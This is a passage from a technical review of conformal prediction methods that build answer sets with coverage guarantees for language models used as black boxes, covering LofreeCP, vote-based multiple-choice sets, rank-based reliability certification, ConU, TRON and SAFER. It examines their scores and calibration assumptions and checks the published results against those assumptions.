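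Entropy can also push every answer above the threshold, which leaves the set empty. The published averages show that empty sets were common when the allowed error rate was high. At α = 0.45 on TriviaQA with Llama-2-13B, the average LofreeCP set held 0.66 answers, so at least 34% of the sets were empty and gave the user no answer. This doesn't violate the coverage guarantee, because the user accepted misses on up to 45% of questions.

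### Tuning the weights

In each trial, Su and colleagues use half the questions for calibration, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. They try every value from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 for both weights, which makes 41 × 41 = 1,681 combinations. For each combination, they compute a threshold from the calibration questions and build prediction sets for the validation questions. They then use the best combination, presumably the one with the smallest sets, on the test questions.

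The formal guarantee doesn't quite cover this procedure. Each combination of weights is evaluated on the validation questions with a threshold computed from the calibration set, so a combination is more likely to be chosen if its threshold happens to be low. The final score then depends on the calibration data, which the counting proof doesn't allow. With 5,000 calibration questions for TriviaQA the effect should be tiny, and average coverage was at or above the target in all 30 free-text settings that Su and colleagues tabulate. With 200 calibration questions the effect might not be tiny. A user can avoid the problem by choosing the weights entirely on separate questions, with thresholds computed from those questions, and then calibrating on data not used in that choice.

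The paper's proof of coverage doesn't address this. It derives coverage from the fact that the sets never shrink as α falls, but that is also true of sets that are always empty.

### Correct answers that never appear

When sampling misses the correct answer to a calibration question, LofreeCP assigns that answer an infinite score. The question therefore counts as a miss at any finite threshold, as it would if the user asked it after calibration.

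Suppose there are 100 calibration questions, the error rate α is 0.25, and the samples for 15 questions never include the correct answer. The threshold is the 76th smallest score. Those 15 questions have infinite scores and rank last, so the threshold has to admit 76 of the 85 correct answers that did appear. If the user dropped the 15 questions instead, the threshold would be the 65th smallest of 85 scores. Sampling would still miss the correct answer to new questions at the same rate, so coverage would be about 64% instead of 75%. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to a score that runs from 0 to 1. It gives a question with no matching answer a score of 1 and marks it as impossible to cover from the samples.

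Since infinite scores limit the coverage a user can ask for, Su and colleagues chose a range of error rates separately for each model and dataset. For TriviaQA, the lowest error rate was 0.2 with Llama-2-13B, 0.25 with WizardLM-v1.2 and 0.475 with Vicuna-v1.5 (the last two are fine-tuned relatives of the Llama models). For WebQuestions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, the lowest rates were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.575 for the same models in the same order. None of the tables of free-text results has a coverage target above 80%, and one target is as low as 35%, so these results are little guide to how LofreeCP would perform at the 90% or 95% a cautious user would probably choose.

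Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *COPU*, ran LofreeCP on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7b, and it missed all eight coverage targets from 68% to 75%. Coverage stayed between 64.0% and 64.9%, and the average set had about 3.1 answers throughout. This lack of variation suggests that the threshold was infinite for every target, so that every sampled answer went into the set and coverage equaled the share of questions with a correct sample. Their own method does track its targets, but it adds the reference answer to the candidates whenever sampling misses it, even for test questions, where a real user wouldn't have the reference. It also scores the candidates with token probabilities, so it can't be used with a closed model.

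### Set sizes against methods with token probabilities

Su and colleagues ran all their experiments on open-weight models, which they treated as closed. They needed token probabilities to run the competing methods, and they cite cost as the reason for not testing proprietary models such as GPT-4. They drew 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and 5,000 from WebQuestions, and averaged every result over 50 trials.

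Three of the baselines are conformal methods that use token probabilities. One is ordinary split conformal prediction, with a score based on the answer's length-adjusted probability. Another, Sorted Adaptive Prediction Sets (SAPS), keeps only the highest probability and replaces the others with weighted values. The third is Conformal Language Modeling, which has a calibrated stopping rule. Two other baselines are simple rules without a guarantee. One returns the K most probable answers, and the other returns the K most frequent.

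The table gives average set sizes from the April 2024 version of the paper. Su and colleagues published the paper that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference.

| Model and dataset | α | LofreeCP | Conformal Language Modeling | Split conformal with probabilities | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 0.20 | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.25 | 2.74 |
| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 0.25 | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.59 | 1.80 |
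| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 0.30 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.21 | 1.55 |
| Llama-2-13B, WebQuestions | 0.35 | 5.33 | 4.54 | 4.61 | 5.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, WebQuestions | 0.40 | 2.68 | 2.86 | 3.01 | 3.39 |
| WizardLM, TriviaQA | 0.25 | 4.07 | 3.01 | 3.29 | 3.83 |
| WizardLM, TriviaQA | 0.30 | 1.92 | 2.20 | 2.15 | 2.30 |
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.475 | 2.27 | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.30 |

In 27 of the 30 free-text settings, LofreeCP had the smallest average set size of the four conformal methods. It tied in one setting and lost in two. This is a strong result for a method that uses only text, but most of the margins are small. For example, at α = 0.25 on TriviaQA with Llama-2-13B, its sets are smaller than those of Conformal Language Modeling by an average of 0.12 answers per question, or about 8%.

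The two losses are larger. LofreeCP's sets were 17% longer than those of Conformal Language Modeling on WebQuestions with Llama-2-13B at α = 0.35, and 35% longer on TriviaQA with WizardLM at α = 0.25. In both cases, all three conformal methods that use token probabilities did better than LofreeCP. Both losses came at the lowest error rate tested for that model and dataset, where the threshold has to admit rare answers. Frequency ranks rare answers poorly, so token probabilities should help most there. LofreeCP still led at Vicuna's lowest error rates, but two losses of this size are a reason to doubt that its advantage would last at 90% coverage.

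Many of LofreeCP's wins come from settings that leave little room for improvement. Llama-2-13B's most frequent answer was right for 66.5% of TriviaQA questions, so a user willing to accept α = 0.35 could return that answer every time. LofreeCP's sets averaged 0.90 answers at that error rate, and the reduction from one answer per question comes from leaving some sets empty. The comparison with a simple frequency rule is more meaningful at α = 0.20, where returning the K most frequent answers took 2.70 answers per question to reach 80% coverage and LofreeCP took 2.19.

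Some of the competitors' numbers are also suspect. On WebQuestions with Vicuna, the results for Conformal Language Modeling and SAPS agree to the last digit on coverage, set size and a third measure at all four error rates. With WizardLM, they agree at two of the four. Two different methods are unlikely to produce identical results six times, so someone probably copied one method's results into the other's row. LofreeCP's margins over at least one of the two methods are therefore unreliable in these cases.

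Su and colleagues also report size-stratified coverage, which groups the questions by the size of their prediction sets and takes the coverage of the worst group. It is meant to reveal whether a method covers easy questions but neglects hard ones. LofreeCP usually does well on this measure, with 84.1% on TriviaQA at α = 0.45. This is higher than the overall coverage of 55.2% because the calculation leaves out empty sets, which cover nothing, and any group with no more than a tenth of the questions. The 84.1% is therefore best read as the approximate accuracy of LofreeCP when it gave an answer.

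On the same 16 MMLU subjects that Kumar and colleagues used, at α = 0.2, LofreeCP had the smallest sets in nine subjects and tied for the smallest in three. In some business subjects, such as public relations, its sets were slightly larger than those of methods that use token probabilities. Su and colleagues suggest that the model's probabilities are better calibrated in business than in science. Kumar and colleagues' results are evidence against this, since marketing had the widest gap between confidence and accuracy of all 16 subjects, but they tested an earlier model, LLaMA-13B.

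In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 papers and analyzed the performance of 30 methods. On average, logit-free methods had smaller coverage errors and shorter sets than methods that use logits, especially for open-ended generation. Ashby and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that agreement between samples may capture correctness more directly than token probabilities do. The coverage result deserves some caution, because if researchers test a logit-free method only at error rates its samples can reach, as Su and colleagues did, its coverage error will be small almost by construction.

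### Ablation, sampling budget and temperature

Su and colleagues tested the score on TriviaQA, with 20 samples per question, after removing entropy, similarity or both. Frequency alone gave the largest sets and overshot the coverage target the most, as expected when answers tie in frequency. At α = 0.2, the full score reduced the set size by about a third, from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27. Adding only entropy or only similarity to frequency also shrank the sets, but by less than adding both. The 4.27 is almost twice the 2.19 in the main results for the same dataset and error rate, so the ablation probably used the smaller Llama-2-7b or fewer samples.

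Larger sampling budgets generally gave smaller prediction sets. Su and colleagues varied the budget from 10 to 40 samples in steps of five, using Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, and saw the largest effect at low error rates. The one exception was at α = 0.2, where 15 samples did worse than 10. They suspect that 15 samples bring in more stray answers but are still too few to rank them well. It could also be chance, because the 50 trials average over random calibration splits but may well have reused the same sampled answers, which would leave the randomness in sampling in place.

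The sampling budget matters more to someone who pays per reply. With 30 samples per question, 1,000 calibration questions require 30,000 replies before the first real question, and the validation questions add more. Each real question then requires another 30 replies.

Temperature also affects set size. Of five settings between 0.5 and 1.5, 0.75 gave the smallest sets. Sets grew steadily at higher temperatures, where the model produces more stray answers. Sets were also larger at 0.5, possibly because the samples were too uniform to include alternatives. Some closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra, don't accept a custom temperature, so their users can't make this adjustment.

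### Using the score on long answers

Frequency is informative only if the model repeats its answers, and it seldom repeats whole paragraphs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, where they used the LofreeCP score to give unreliable answers less weight in training. They trained language models on pairs of answers in which an AI judge had marked one as better. Their method builds prediction sets at 50% and 80% coverage and weights each pair according to the sets that its two answers fall into.

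The data included summaries and long answers to questions, so Chen and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.15 to get repeated answers. Such a low temperature exaggerates differences in probability. If two next tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, they have about 94% and 6% at 0.15. An answer can then recur in most of the samples even if it was only slightly more probable than the alternatives, so a high frequency is weaker evidence than it would be at a normal temperature.

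The weighting still improved the trained models by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100, with GPT-4o as the judge. Those gains don't show whether the sets reached their target coverage, and Chen and colleagues calibrated on only 100 examples per dataset. Using Llama-2-7b on a summarization dataset, they also tried a score based on token probabilities, which let them sample at a temperature of 0.7. It did better than the LofreeCP score.

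## Voting over fixed options and agent answers

Frequency works best as a score when a model has few answers to choose from, because its samples then repeat often. Twenty samples on a four-option exam question can produce at most four different answers, all of which the user knows before asking. LofreeCP combines frequency with entropy and similarity, and it had the smallest prediction sets in nine of 16 MMLU subjects. Several other methods only count how many samples chose each option.

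### Twenty votes on four options

In *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, Yang and Liu (2025) drew 20 one-token answers to each question at temperature 1.0. They treated six open-weight models as closed; the largest was Vicuna-13B. The questions came from MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder version with up to ten options) and two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA.

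The method uses the votes in two separate calculations, one for predictive entropy and one for prediction sets. Predictive entropy is −Σ F log F, the entropy LofreeCP uses but without the normalization. Votes of 17 and 3 give 0.61 bits, a unanimous vote gives 0, and an even split among four options gives the maximum of 2 bits. The prediction sets depend only on the frequencies, and each option's score is 1 minus its frequency.

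Yang and Liu set the threshold in the usual way, except that their printed formula appears to round the rank, (n + 1)(1 − α), down instead of up. With 100 calibration questions and α = 0.1, that gives rank 90 and a guarantee of 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the 90% target. Rounding up raises the guarantee to 90.1%.

Yang and Liu split the questions in eight subjects in half 100 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The average miss rate stayed at or below α. More accurate models had smaller prediction sets at the same coverage.

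### Entropy from votes and entropy from logits

Yang and Liu used entropy to predict whether a question's most frequent answer was right. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the averages over the six models:

| Benchmark | Entropy from logits | Entropy from 20 votes |
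|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.661 | 0.673 |
| MedMCQA | 0.618 | 0.626 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| MedQA | 0.599 | 0.598 |

Yang and Liu conclude that votes generally outperform logits, but the votes lead by at most 1.2 points, which is weak evidence for that. For one-token answers, the logits give the option probabilities exactly and the votes estimate the same probabilities with some noise, so the votes are unlikely to contain much more information.

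*Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with four small models. Logits scored higher than votes in 11 of 12 cases, by about four points on average. The widest gap was for Qwen2.5-3B on MMLU, with 0.778 for logits and 0.621 for votes. Yang and Liu tested the same model on MMLU and got 0.627 for logits and 0.638 for votes. The two papers therefore differ mostly in their logit scores. They may have used different questions or computed the logit score differently. Votes are probably a little worse than logits here, but good enough for a user who has no logits.

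### Options with no votes

An option that the model picks with probability 5% gets no votes in 20 samples about 36% of the time. If the options are a fixed list, it can still get the worst score, 1, and enter the prediction set, whereas on an open-ended question the user would never learn of it. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) builds its sets only from options that the samples named, so its guarantee is meaningful only above a minimum error rate. Scoring every option on the list, including those with no votes, removes that minimum.

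Suppose the votes are 17 for A, 3 for B and none for C or D. The scores are 0.15, 0.85, 1 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 gives the set {A}, a threshold of 0.9 gives {A, B}, and a threshold of 1 gives all four options. No threshold gives a set of three options, because C and D have the same score.

Su and colleagues warn that scores based on frequency alone cluster at a few values, and the cluster at 1 is the most harmful. If the correct option gets no votes in much more than a fraction α of the calibration questions, the threshold is 1 and every set includes every option. Such sets always contain the correct option but rule nothing out. In Ke and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-3B on MMLU, the average set held 4.00 options at α = 0.2 and 1.06 at α = 0.3. On MedQA, the same model's sets held all four options up to α = 0.5.

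Breaking ties at random avoids the jump. The user gives each option a random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to order options with equal scores, both in calibration and on new questions. Suppose the correct option had at least one vote in 84 of 99 calibration questions and none in the other 15. For α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score, which is the sixth of the 15 tied ones. A new option with no votes enters the prediction set if its random number is smaller than that of the sixth tied option, which happens with probability 6/16, or 37.5%.

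The set for the example then always contains A and B, and C and D each have a 37.5% chance of being included. The set holds 2.75 options on average instead of four, and coverage over all questions falls from 100% to the requested 90%. But identical votes can produce {A, B, C} on one run and {A, B, D} on another by chance alone. Any tie-break that the user fixes before calibration preserves the guarantee, so using an open-weight model to rank C and D would be better than using a random number.

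Ignoring ties is worse than breaking them at random. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (Ye, 2025) builds the sets from p-values. To get an option's p-value, it counts the calibration scores strictly higher than the option's own, adds 1, and divides the total by n + 1. The option enters the set if its p-value exceeds α. An option without votes has the maximum score of 1, so its p-value is always the lowest possible, 1/(n + 1), and it stays out of the set at any α that n calibration questions can support.

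The printed rule can even reject a unanimous answer. If the correct option got all 20 votes in 95 of 99 calibration questions, only four calibration scores are above 0, so a new unanimous answer has a p-value of 5/100 and is rejected at α = 0.1. Ke and colleagues also count tied scores, which prevents both problems. Ye's experiments probably didn't follow the printed rule with 20-vote scores, because the reported error rates are closer to α than such coarse scores should produce.

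### Votes from larger models

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied Ke and colleagues' method to three open-weight models with 70 billion parameters, using 870 clinical questions and a coverage target of 90%. They shuffled the options before each of the 20 draws so that a model's bias toward a particular letter would not look like agreement on an answer.

| Model | Votes needed to enter the set | Coverage | Average set size | Correct option got at least one vote |
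|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7 | 85.5% | 1.08 | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 5 | 93.8% | 1.18 | 98.3% |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 4 | 90.1% | 1.40 | 96.2% |

These models seldom gave the correct option no votes, so the thresholds stayed well below 1 and the sets were small. The 85.5% coverage was 4.5 points below the target, a shortfall too large to be likely by chance with 1,920 calibration questions. Testoni and Calixto attribute it to overconfidence and poor generalization from calibration to test data, but overconfidence alone can't break the guarantee. The calibration questions came from a separate validation set and probably weren't exchangeable with the test questions.

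### Ranking answers by votes

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses votes to decide whether a model is reliable enough to deploy on a task. The "agents" in its experiments are models that answer one question in a single turn.

The method samples ten replies to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and reduces each reply to a standard form, such as a number or an option. It then ranks the distinct answers by votes, with ties in random order. A calibration question's score is the rank of its highest-ranked acceptable answer. The usual conformal rule turns these scores into a threshold M, and the prediction set for a new question is its M most frequent answers.

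The reliability level is the number of calibration questions whose top answer is acceptable, divided by n + 1. GPT-4.1's published level on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, is 94.6%, which corresponds to 474 of 500 questions (474/501 = 0.946). The reliability level is also the highest coverage a user can request and still get single-answer sets.

In plainer terms, it is the accuracy of the majority vote on the calibration questions, reduced by a fraction of a point. It isn't a guaranteed minimum. Mouzouni calculates that a single calibration set overstates the true accuracy 40–47% of the time, and therefore also gives a lower bound with 95% confidence, shown here in parentheses:

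| Task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 (92.9) | 96.0 (94.5) | 89.8 (87.5) | 95.4 (93.8) | 93.8 (91.9) |
| MMLU | 83.4 (80.6) | 81.6 (78.7) | 66.5 (63.0) | 66.7 (63.2) | 77.8 (74.7) |
| TruthfulQA | 96.8 (95.3) | – | – | 85.3 (82.4) | 84.8 (81.8) |
| BigBench | 75.4 (68.9) | – | – | – | – |
| HumanEval | 69.9 (61.4) | – | – | – | – |

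BigBench here means 250 multiple-choice questions about movie recommendations, HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and TruthfulQA asks open-ended questions.

The three GPT-4.1 models are closed, and Mouzouni sampled them through an API. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small have open weights. A supplementary run used GPT-5 mini, which is also closed, with a limit of 512 output tokens, including reasoning. It did worse than GPT-4.1 on all five tasks, but this reflects the limit more than the model's ability. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

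Voting improved accuracy only slightly on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1's error rate on MMLU was 21.2% with one sample and 20.4% with ten. On GSM8K, the error rate fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Someone who wants only the reliability level on a task like MMLU could get nearly the same number from one sample per question.

The TruthfulQA and HumanEval figures need more caution. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 judges whether each answer is correct, including its own, without seeing a reference answer. On the other four tasks, the same judge marked 77–94% of GPT-4.1's incorrect answers as correct, so the 96.8% mostly measures how often GPT-4.1 accepts its own answers.

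On HumanEval, the method runs each program against unit tests and counts "pass" as one answer and each type of error as a separate answer. If four programs pass, three give wrong results and three time out, "pass" wins the vote even though most of the programs fail. This procedure can assess a model on a benchmark, but it doesn't help a user choose a program for a new problem, because counting the votes requires unit tests, and a user who has them can check each program directly.

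### When no sample is correct

None of GPT-4.1's 20 samples was acceptable on 26.8% of HumanEval test problems, 20.8% of BigBench questions and 15.2% of MMLU questions, so no set of sampled answers can cover them. Mouzouni handles this by adding an "everything else" label, ranked one place after the last sampled answer. If no acceptable answer appeared in the samples, the question's score is the label's rank.

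The guarantee then changes. With probability at least 1 − α, the set contains either an acceptable answer or, if sampling missed every acceptable answer, the label. These are GPT-4.1's results at α = 0.1:

| Task | M | Sets with an acceptable answer | Same, also crediting the label | Sets that carry the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA | 1 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0% |
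| MMLU | 2 | 83.8% | 98.0% | 88.6% |
| BigBench | 2 | 79.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| HumanEval | 2 | 70.7% | 96.3% | 72.0% |

When M = 2, the warning label appears on the wrong questions, because it enters the answer set exactly when all the samples agree. If ten samples split seven to three between B and C, the order is B, C, label, and the set is {B, C}, with no warning. If all ten are B, the order is B, label, and the set contains B and the label. Mouzouni acknowledges that in this situation the label is "blunt" and gives little information about individual questions.

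The "everything else" label also makes poor use of MMLU's fixed list of options. When all ten samples agree, the label covers the other three options, so the set excludes nothing. The reported average set size is 1.11, but that doesn't count the label. Counting the options it stands for raises the average to about 3.8 of the four.

Scoring the whole list would do better. In the same data, ten samples named 1.13 different options on average and included the correct one for 84% of questions. Including each unsampled option with probability 37.5%, as in the tie-breaking example, would raise coverage by about 6 points, to 90%, with about 2.2 options per question. The extra options would still be chosen at random, because ten unanimous votes for a wrong answer don't indicate which of the others is right.

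### What a rank discards

Two answers get ranks 1 and 2 whether the votes split 9 to 1 or 6 to 4, so with M = 2 both enter the set in either case. A frequency score distinguishes the two splits. With a threshold of 0.7, an answer needs at least three of ten votes, so the set contains one answer for the 9-to-1 split and two for the 6-to-4 split.

For a single question, ranking the answers gives the same order as their frequencies, apart from ties. But a conformal threshold also compares answers to different questions, and under ranking all second-place answers count as equally plausible, whatever their frequencies.

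Mouzouni compared the two scores on identical samples, ten per question, at a target of 90%:

| Model and task | Coverage, rank | Set size, rank | Coverage, frequency | Set size, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 95.6% | 1.00 | 95.2% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GSM8K | 95.0% | 1.35 | 92.4% | 1.02 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU | 83.8% | 1.11 | 84.0% | 1.13 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, MMLU | 71.2% | 1.17 | 72.0% | 1.20 |

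The rank and frequency scores differ clearly only for GPT-4.1-nano on GSM8K. The model's top answer was right on 450 of the 500 calibration questions, one too few for the conformal rule to set the rank threshold M to 1. M therefore rose to 2, and every question with any disagreement got a second answer. The frequency score added very few second answers and still met the target. M is also unstable in such borderline cases. Over 100 random splits of the data, it was 1 in 82 and 2 in 18. It never changed for the five other combinations of model and task that Mouzouni tested this way.

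On MMLU, both scores miss the target because the comparison allows only sampled options into the sets. The frequency threshold reached 1, so Ke and colleagues' rule would have returned all four options.

Mouzouni defends ranks as easier to read, since a threshold of 2 just means "the top two answers", but doesn't claim that they give better coverage. That is a fair point for someone deciding whether to deploy a model. For a user who will read the sets, frequency is the better score, because it needs no extra computation and can leave out a runner-up with a single vote.

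## ConU, TRON and SAFER: from assuming a correct sample to limiting the risk of missing one

Open-ended questions have no fixed list of options, so a set of sampled answers contains an admissible answer only if the model produces one. ConU, TRON and SAFER, which share an author, Qingni Wang, handle sampling failures differently. ConU assumes they don't happen. TRON calibrates the number of samples to make them rare, but still needs an admissible sample for every calibration question. SAFER removes that requirement, and returns no answers if the model fails too often.

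### A score that compares an answer with every cluster

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, draw ten answers to each question and group them into semantic clusters. The nonconformity score of an answer is

U = 1 − λF − (1 − λ) × (1/K) × Σ SₖFₖ

F is the frequency of the answer's own cluster, and K is the number of clusters. Sₖ is the similarity between the answer and cluster k, which a small language model measures by comparing pairs of texts. Fₖ is the frequency of cluster k. The sum includes the answer's own cluster. The weight λ is 0.5.

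In the earlier example about Emmy Noether, seven of the ten replies were Bryn Mawr, two were Princeton and one was Göttingen. Suppose the similarity is 0.5 between Bryn Mawr and Princeton, 0.3 between Bryn Mawr and Göttingen, and 0.4 between Princeton and Göttingen.

| Answer | F | Σ SₖFₖ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryn Mawr | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Princeton | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Göttingen | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

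LofreeCP compares each answer only with the most frequent one. ConU compares it with all the clusters, so resembling other minority answers also lowers an answer's score somewhat. This reduction is small when the samples scatter across many clusters. The sum in the similarity term can't exceed 1, so with five clusters the term lowers a score by at most 0.1, and the score depends almost entirely on frequency.

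Wang and colleagues also tested how well the score of the most frequent answer predicts whether the model is right. Averaged over five models, the AUROC was 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on MedQA. ConU did better on average than four methods that use token probabilities, but the best earlier text-only method was within 0.01 of ConU on both datasets and slightly ahead on CoQA.

### Tying the score to a correct sample

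For each calibration question, ConU looks for sampled answers that mean the same as the reference answer, defined here as having a similarity of at least 0.7. It uses the score of the most similar one as the calibration score, then sets the threshold by the usual conformal rule. ConU can use "Bryn Mawr, Pennsylvania" to represent the reference "Bryn Mawr", whereas LofreeCP requires an exact match.

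This choice is slightly cautious because it can set the threshold a little higher than necessary. A prediction set succeeds if it contains any admissible sample, and the one closest to the reference doesn't always have the lowest score.

Wang and colleagues tested seven models on TriviaQA, CoQA, MedQA and MedMCQA, turning the two medical exams into open-ended questions. At a 90% target, coverage ranged from 90.2% to 100% over the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and the average set size ranged from 1.03 to 4.28 answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only closed model, had sets of about 2 to 2.5 answers on average. Coverage also met targets of 95% and 99% in every case.

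They also report that picking the lowest-scoring answer from each set was between 0.4 and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than using the model's single most likely answer. The conformal threshold can't have caused this gain, because the lowest-scoring sample is in every non-empty set, so the threshold never changes which answer is picked. The gain probably comes from choosing the answer that agrees best with the other samples.

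### What happens when failed questions are dropped

The coverage proof for ConU assumes that the samples for every new question include an admissible answer. It makes the same demand of the calibration questions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, describe ConU as discarding calibration questions that don't meet it, and ConU's first author is one of them. (Their own method keeps those questions by scoring the reference answer itself.)

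As in the LofreeCP example, dropping calibration questions that have no correct sample lowers coverage below the target. Suppose ConU drops 100 of 1,000 calibration questions for this reason and calibrates for 90% coverage on the other 900. About 10% of new questions will also have no correct sample, so overall coverage is about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The miss rate is then about 19%, nearly twice the 10% the user allowed.

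More generally, if sampling fails on a share f of questions, coverage over all questions is about (1 − f)(1 − α). With f = 0.2 and a 90% target, coverage is about 72%. It is still about 90% on the questions where sampling succeeded, but the user can't tell which those are, because the sets for failed questions look the same as the others.

Wang and colleagues defend the assumption with a version of the counting argument. If none of N calibration questions fails, the expected failure rate on a new question is at most 1/(N + 1). For the 900 remaining questions, this bound would be about 0.1%, but the real rate is 10%. The argument would work for a model that reliably produced an admissible answer to every calibration question, but not after someone has removed the failures, because the remaining questions are no longer exchangeable with new ones.

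The published coverage figures need the same qualification. ConU reached 99.8% coverage on TriviaQA with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and ten samples per question. Hu and colleagues tested the closely related LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, also with ten samples and a similarity threshold of 0.7, and found that it produced no admissible answer for 10.1% of questions. Coverage over all those questions therefore could not exceed 89.9%. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the ConU experiments left failed questions out of the test set too, as the assumption requires.

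### Calibrating the number of samples

*Sample then Identify* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRON, which was designed for models that answer questions about videos but works with any model that allows repeated sampling. TRON has two stages, each with its own error rate.

The first stage chooses the sampling budget. A calibration question's score is the number of draws needed to get an admissible answer, so a question first answered correctly on the third draw scores 3. The usual conformal rule sets the budget from these scores. If the budget is 8, the user draws eight answers to every new question. By the counting argument, these include an admissible answer with probability at least 1 − α.

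The second stage filters the samples. TRON clusters them by two-way entailment, scores each answer as 1 minus its frequency, and sets a threshold with error rate β. An admissible answer has to survive both stages, so the overall miss rate is at most

1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ

With α and β both at 0.1, the limit on the error rate is 19%. The same arithmetic lowers ConU's coverage, but TRON includes sampling failure in its stated error rate.

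Wang and colleagues tested eight models on four datasets of video questions. With the 19% limit, prediction sets averaged 1.08 to 1.59 answers for the three closed models (GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5) and 1.12 to 2.81 for the five open models. Replacing frequency with a similarity score much like the second half of ConU's formula reduced the average set size for four open models by 0.04 to 0.28 answers on Video-MME, one of the multiple-choice datasets.

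TRON also compared well with token probabilities on MMLU. With LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, sets based on the model's own probabilities averaged 2.93 options. TRON's averaged 3.06 with five samples, 2.93 with ten and 2.76 with 20. However, the comparison used only questions for which five samples included the correct option. This restriction favors a method that counts votes, because it removes the questions on which the correct option would have had no votes.

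### The assumption that TRON keeps

TRON's first stage still requires an admissible answer for every calibration question. This defeats much of its purpose, because the calculation excludes the questions that are most informative about sampling failure.

The rates that Hu and colleagues measured for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA show how much this matters. Applied to 1,000 calibration questions, they give these counts:

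| Draws per question | Questions with no admissible answer yet |
|---|---|
| 5 | 135 |
| 10 | 101 |
| 15 | 86 |
| 20 | 76 |

Suppose the user stops at 20 draws and wants a failure rate α of at most 10%. TRON's premise excludes the 76 questions that never succeeded, which leaves 924 questions and gives a rank of 833. Since 865 questions succeed within five draws, the calibrated budget is five or fewer, and the model fails on at least 13.5% of new questions.

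Keeping the 76 questions and ranking them last, as LofreeCP does, would fix this without new statistical theory. The rank becomes 901. Ten draws cover 899 questions and 15 cover 914, so the budget is somewhere from 11 to 15 draws. With that budget, the 10% limit holds on average.

The effect also appears in practice. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) tested TRON on TriviaQA with the open model OpenChat-3.5 and kept the failed questions in the test set. At α = 0.03, sampling failed on more than 6% of test questions.

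A smaller problem in the second stage is that TRON's description allows a different number of samples for each calibration question, but frequencies are comparable only if every question has the same number. An answer that appears once has a frequency of 0.2 in five samples and 0.05 in 20. The frequencies for each calibration question should therefore come from the same number of samples as each new question will get.

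### Putting an upper bound on the failure rate

SAFER keeps every calibration question when it chooses the sampling budget. For each possible budget, it counts the questions with no admissible answer and calculates how high the true failure rate could plausibly be.

The calculation uses the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put a confidence interval around a proportion. The bound is the highest failure rate at which the chance of seeing no more failures than were observed is still at least δ, set to 5% in the experiments. With 76 failures in 1,000 questions, the bound is about 9.1%, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing 76 or fewer failures would be below 5%.

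SAFER then picks the smallest budget whose bound is no higher than α. In the TriviaQA example, the bounds for 5, 10, 15 and 20 draws are about 15.4%, 11.8%, 10.2% and 9.1%. For α = 0.1, a budget passes if it has at most 84 failures, and the smallest budget that passes is between 16 and 20 draws per question.

| Rule for setting the budget | Draws per question | Failures in 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
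| TRON, failed questions dropped | 5 or fewer | 135 or more |
| TRON's rule, failed questions kept | 11 to 15 | 86 to 99 |
| SAFER | 16 to 20 | 76 to 84 |

*Conformal Language Modeling* tests its threshold combinations in a fixed order so that running many tests on the same data doesn't make a pass by chance more likely. SAFER also tests many budgets on the same data, but it doesn't need a correction because extra draws never turn a success into a failure. The largest budget whose true failure rate is above α passes whenever a smaller budget does, since it has no more failures. The probability that it passes is at most δ, so the probability of choosing any budget that is too small is also at most δ.

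If even the largest allowed budget fails the test, SAFER abstains on every question, because the test checks the model's overall failure rate and doesn't show which questions are hard. In the example, a user who asks for α = 0.05 with a cap of 20 draws gets no answers, since the bound at 20 draws is 9.1%.

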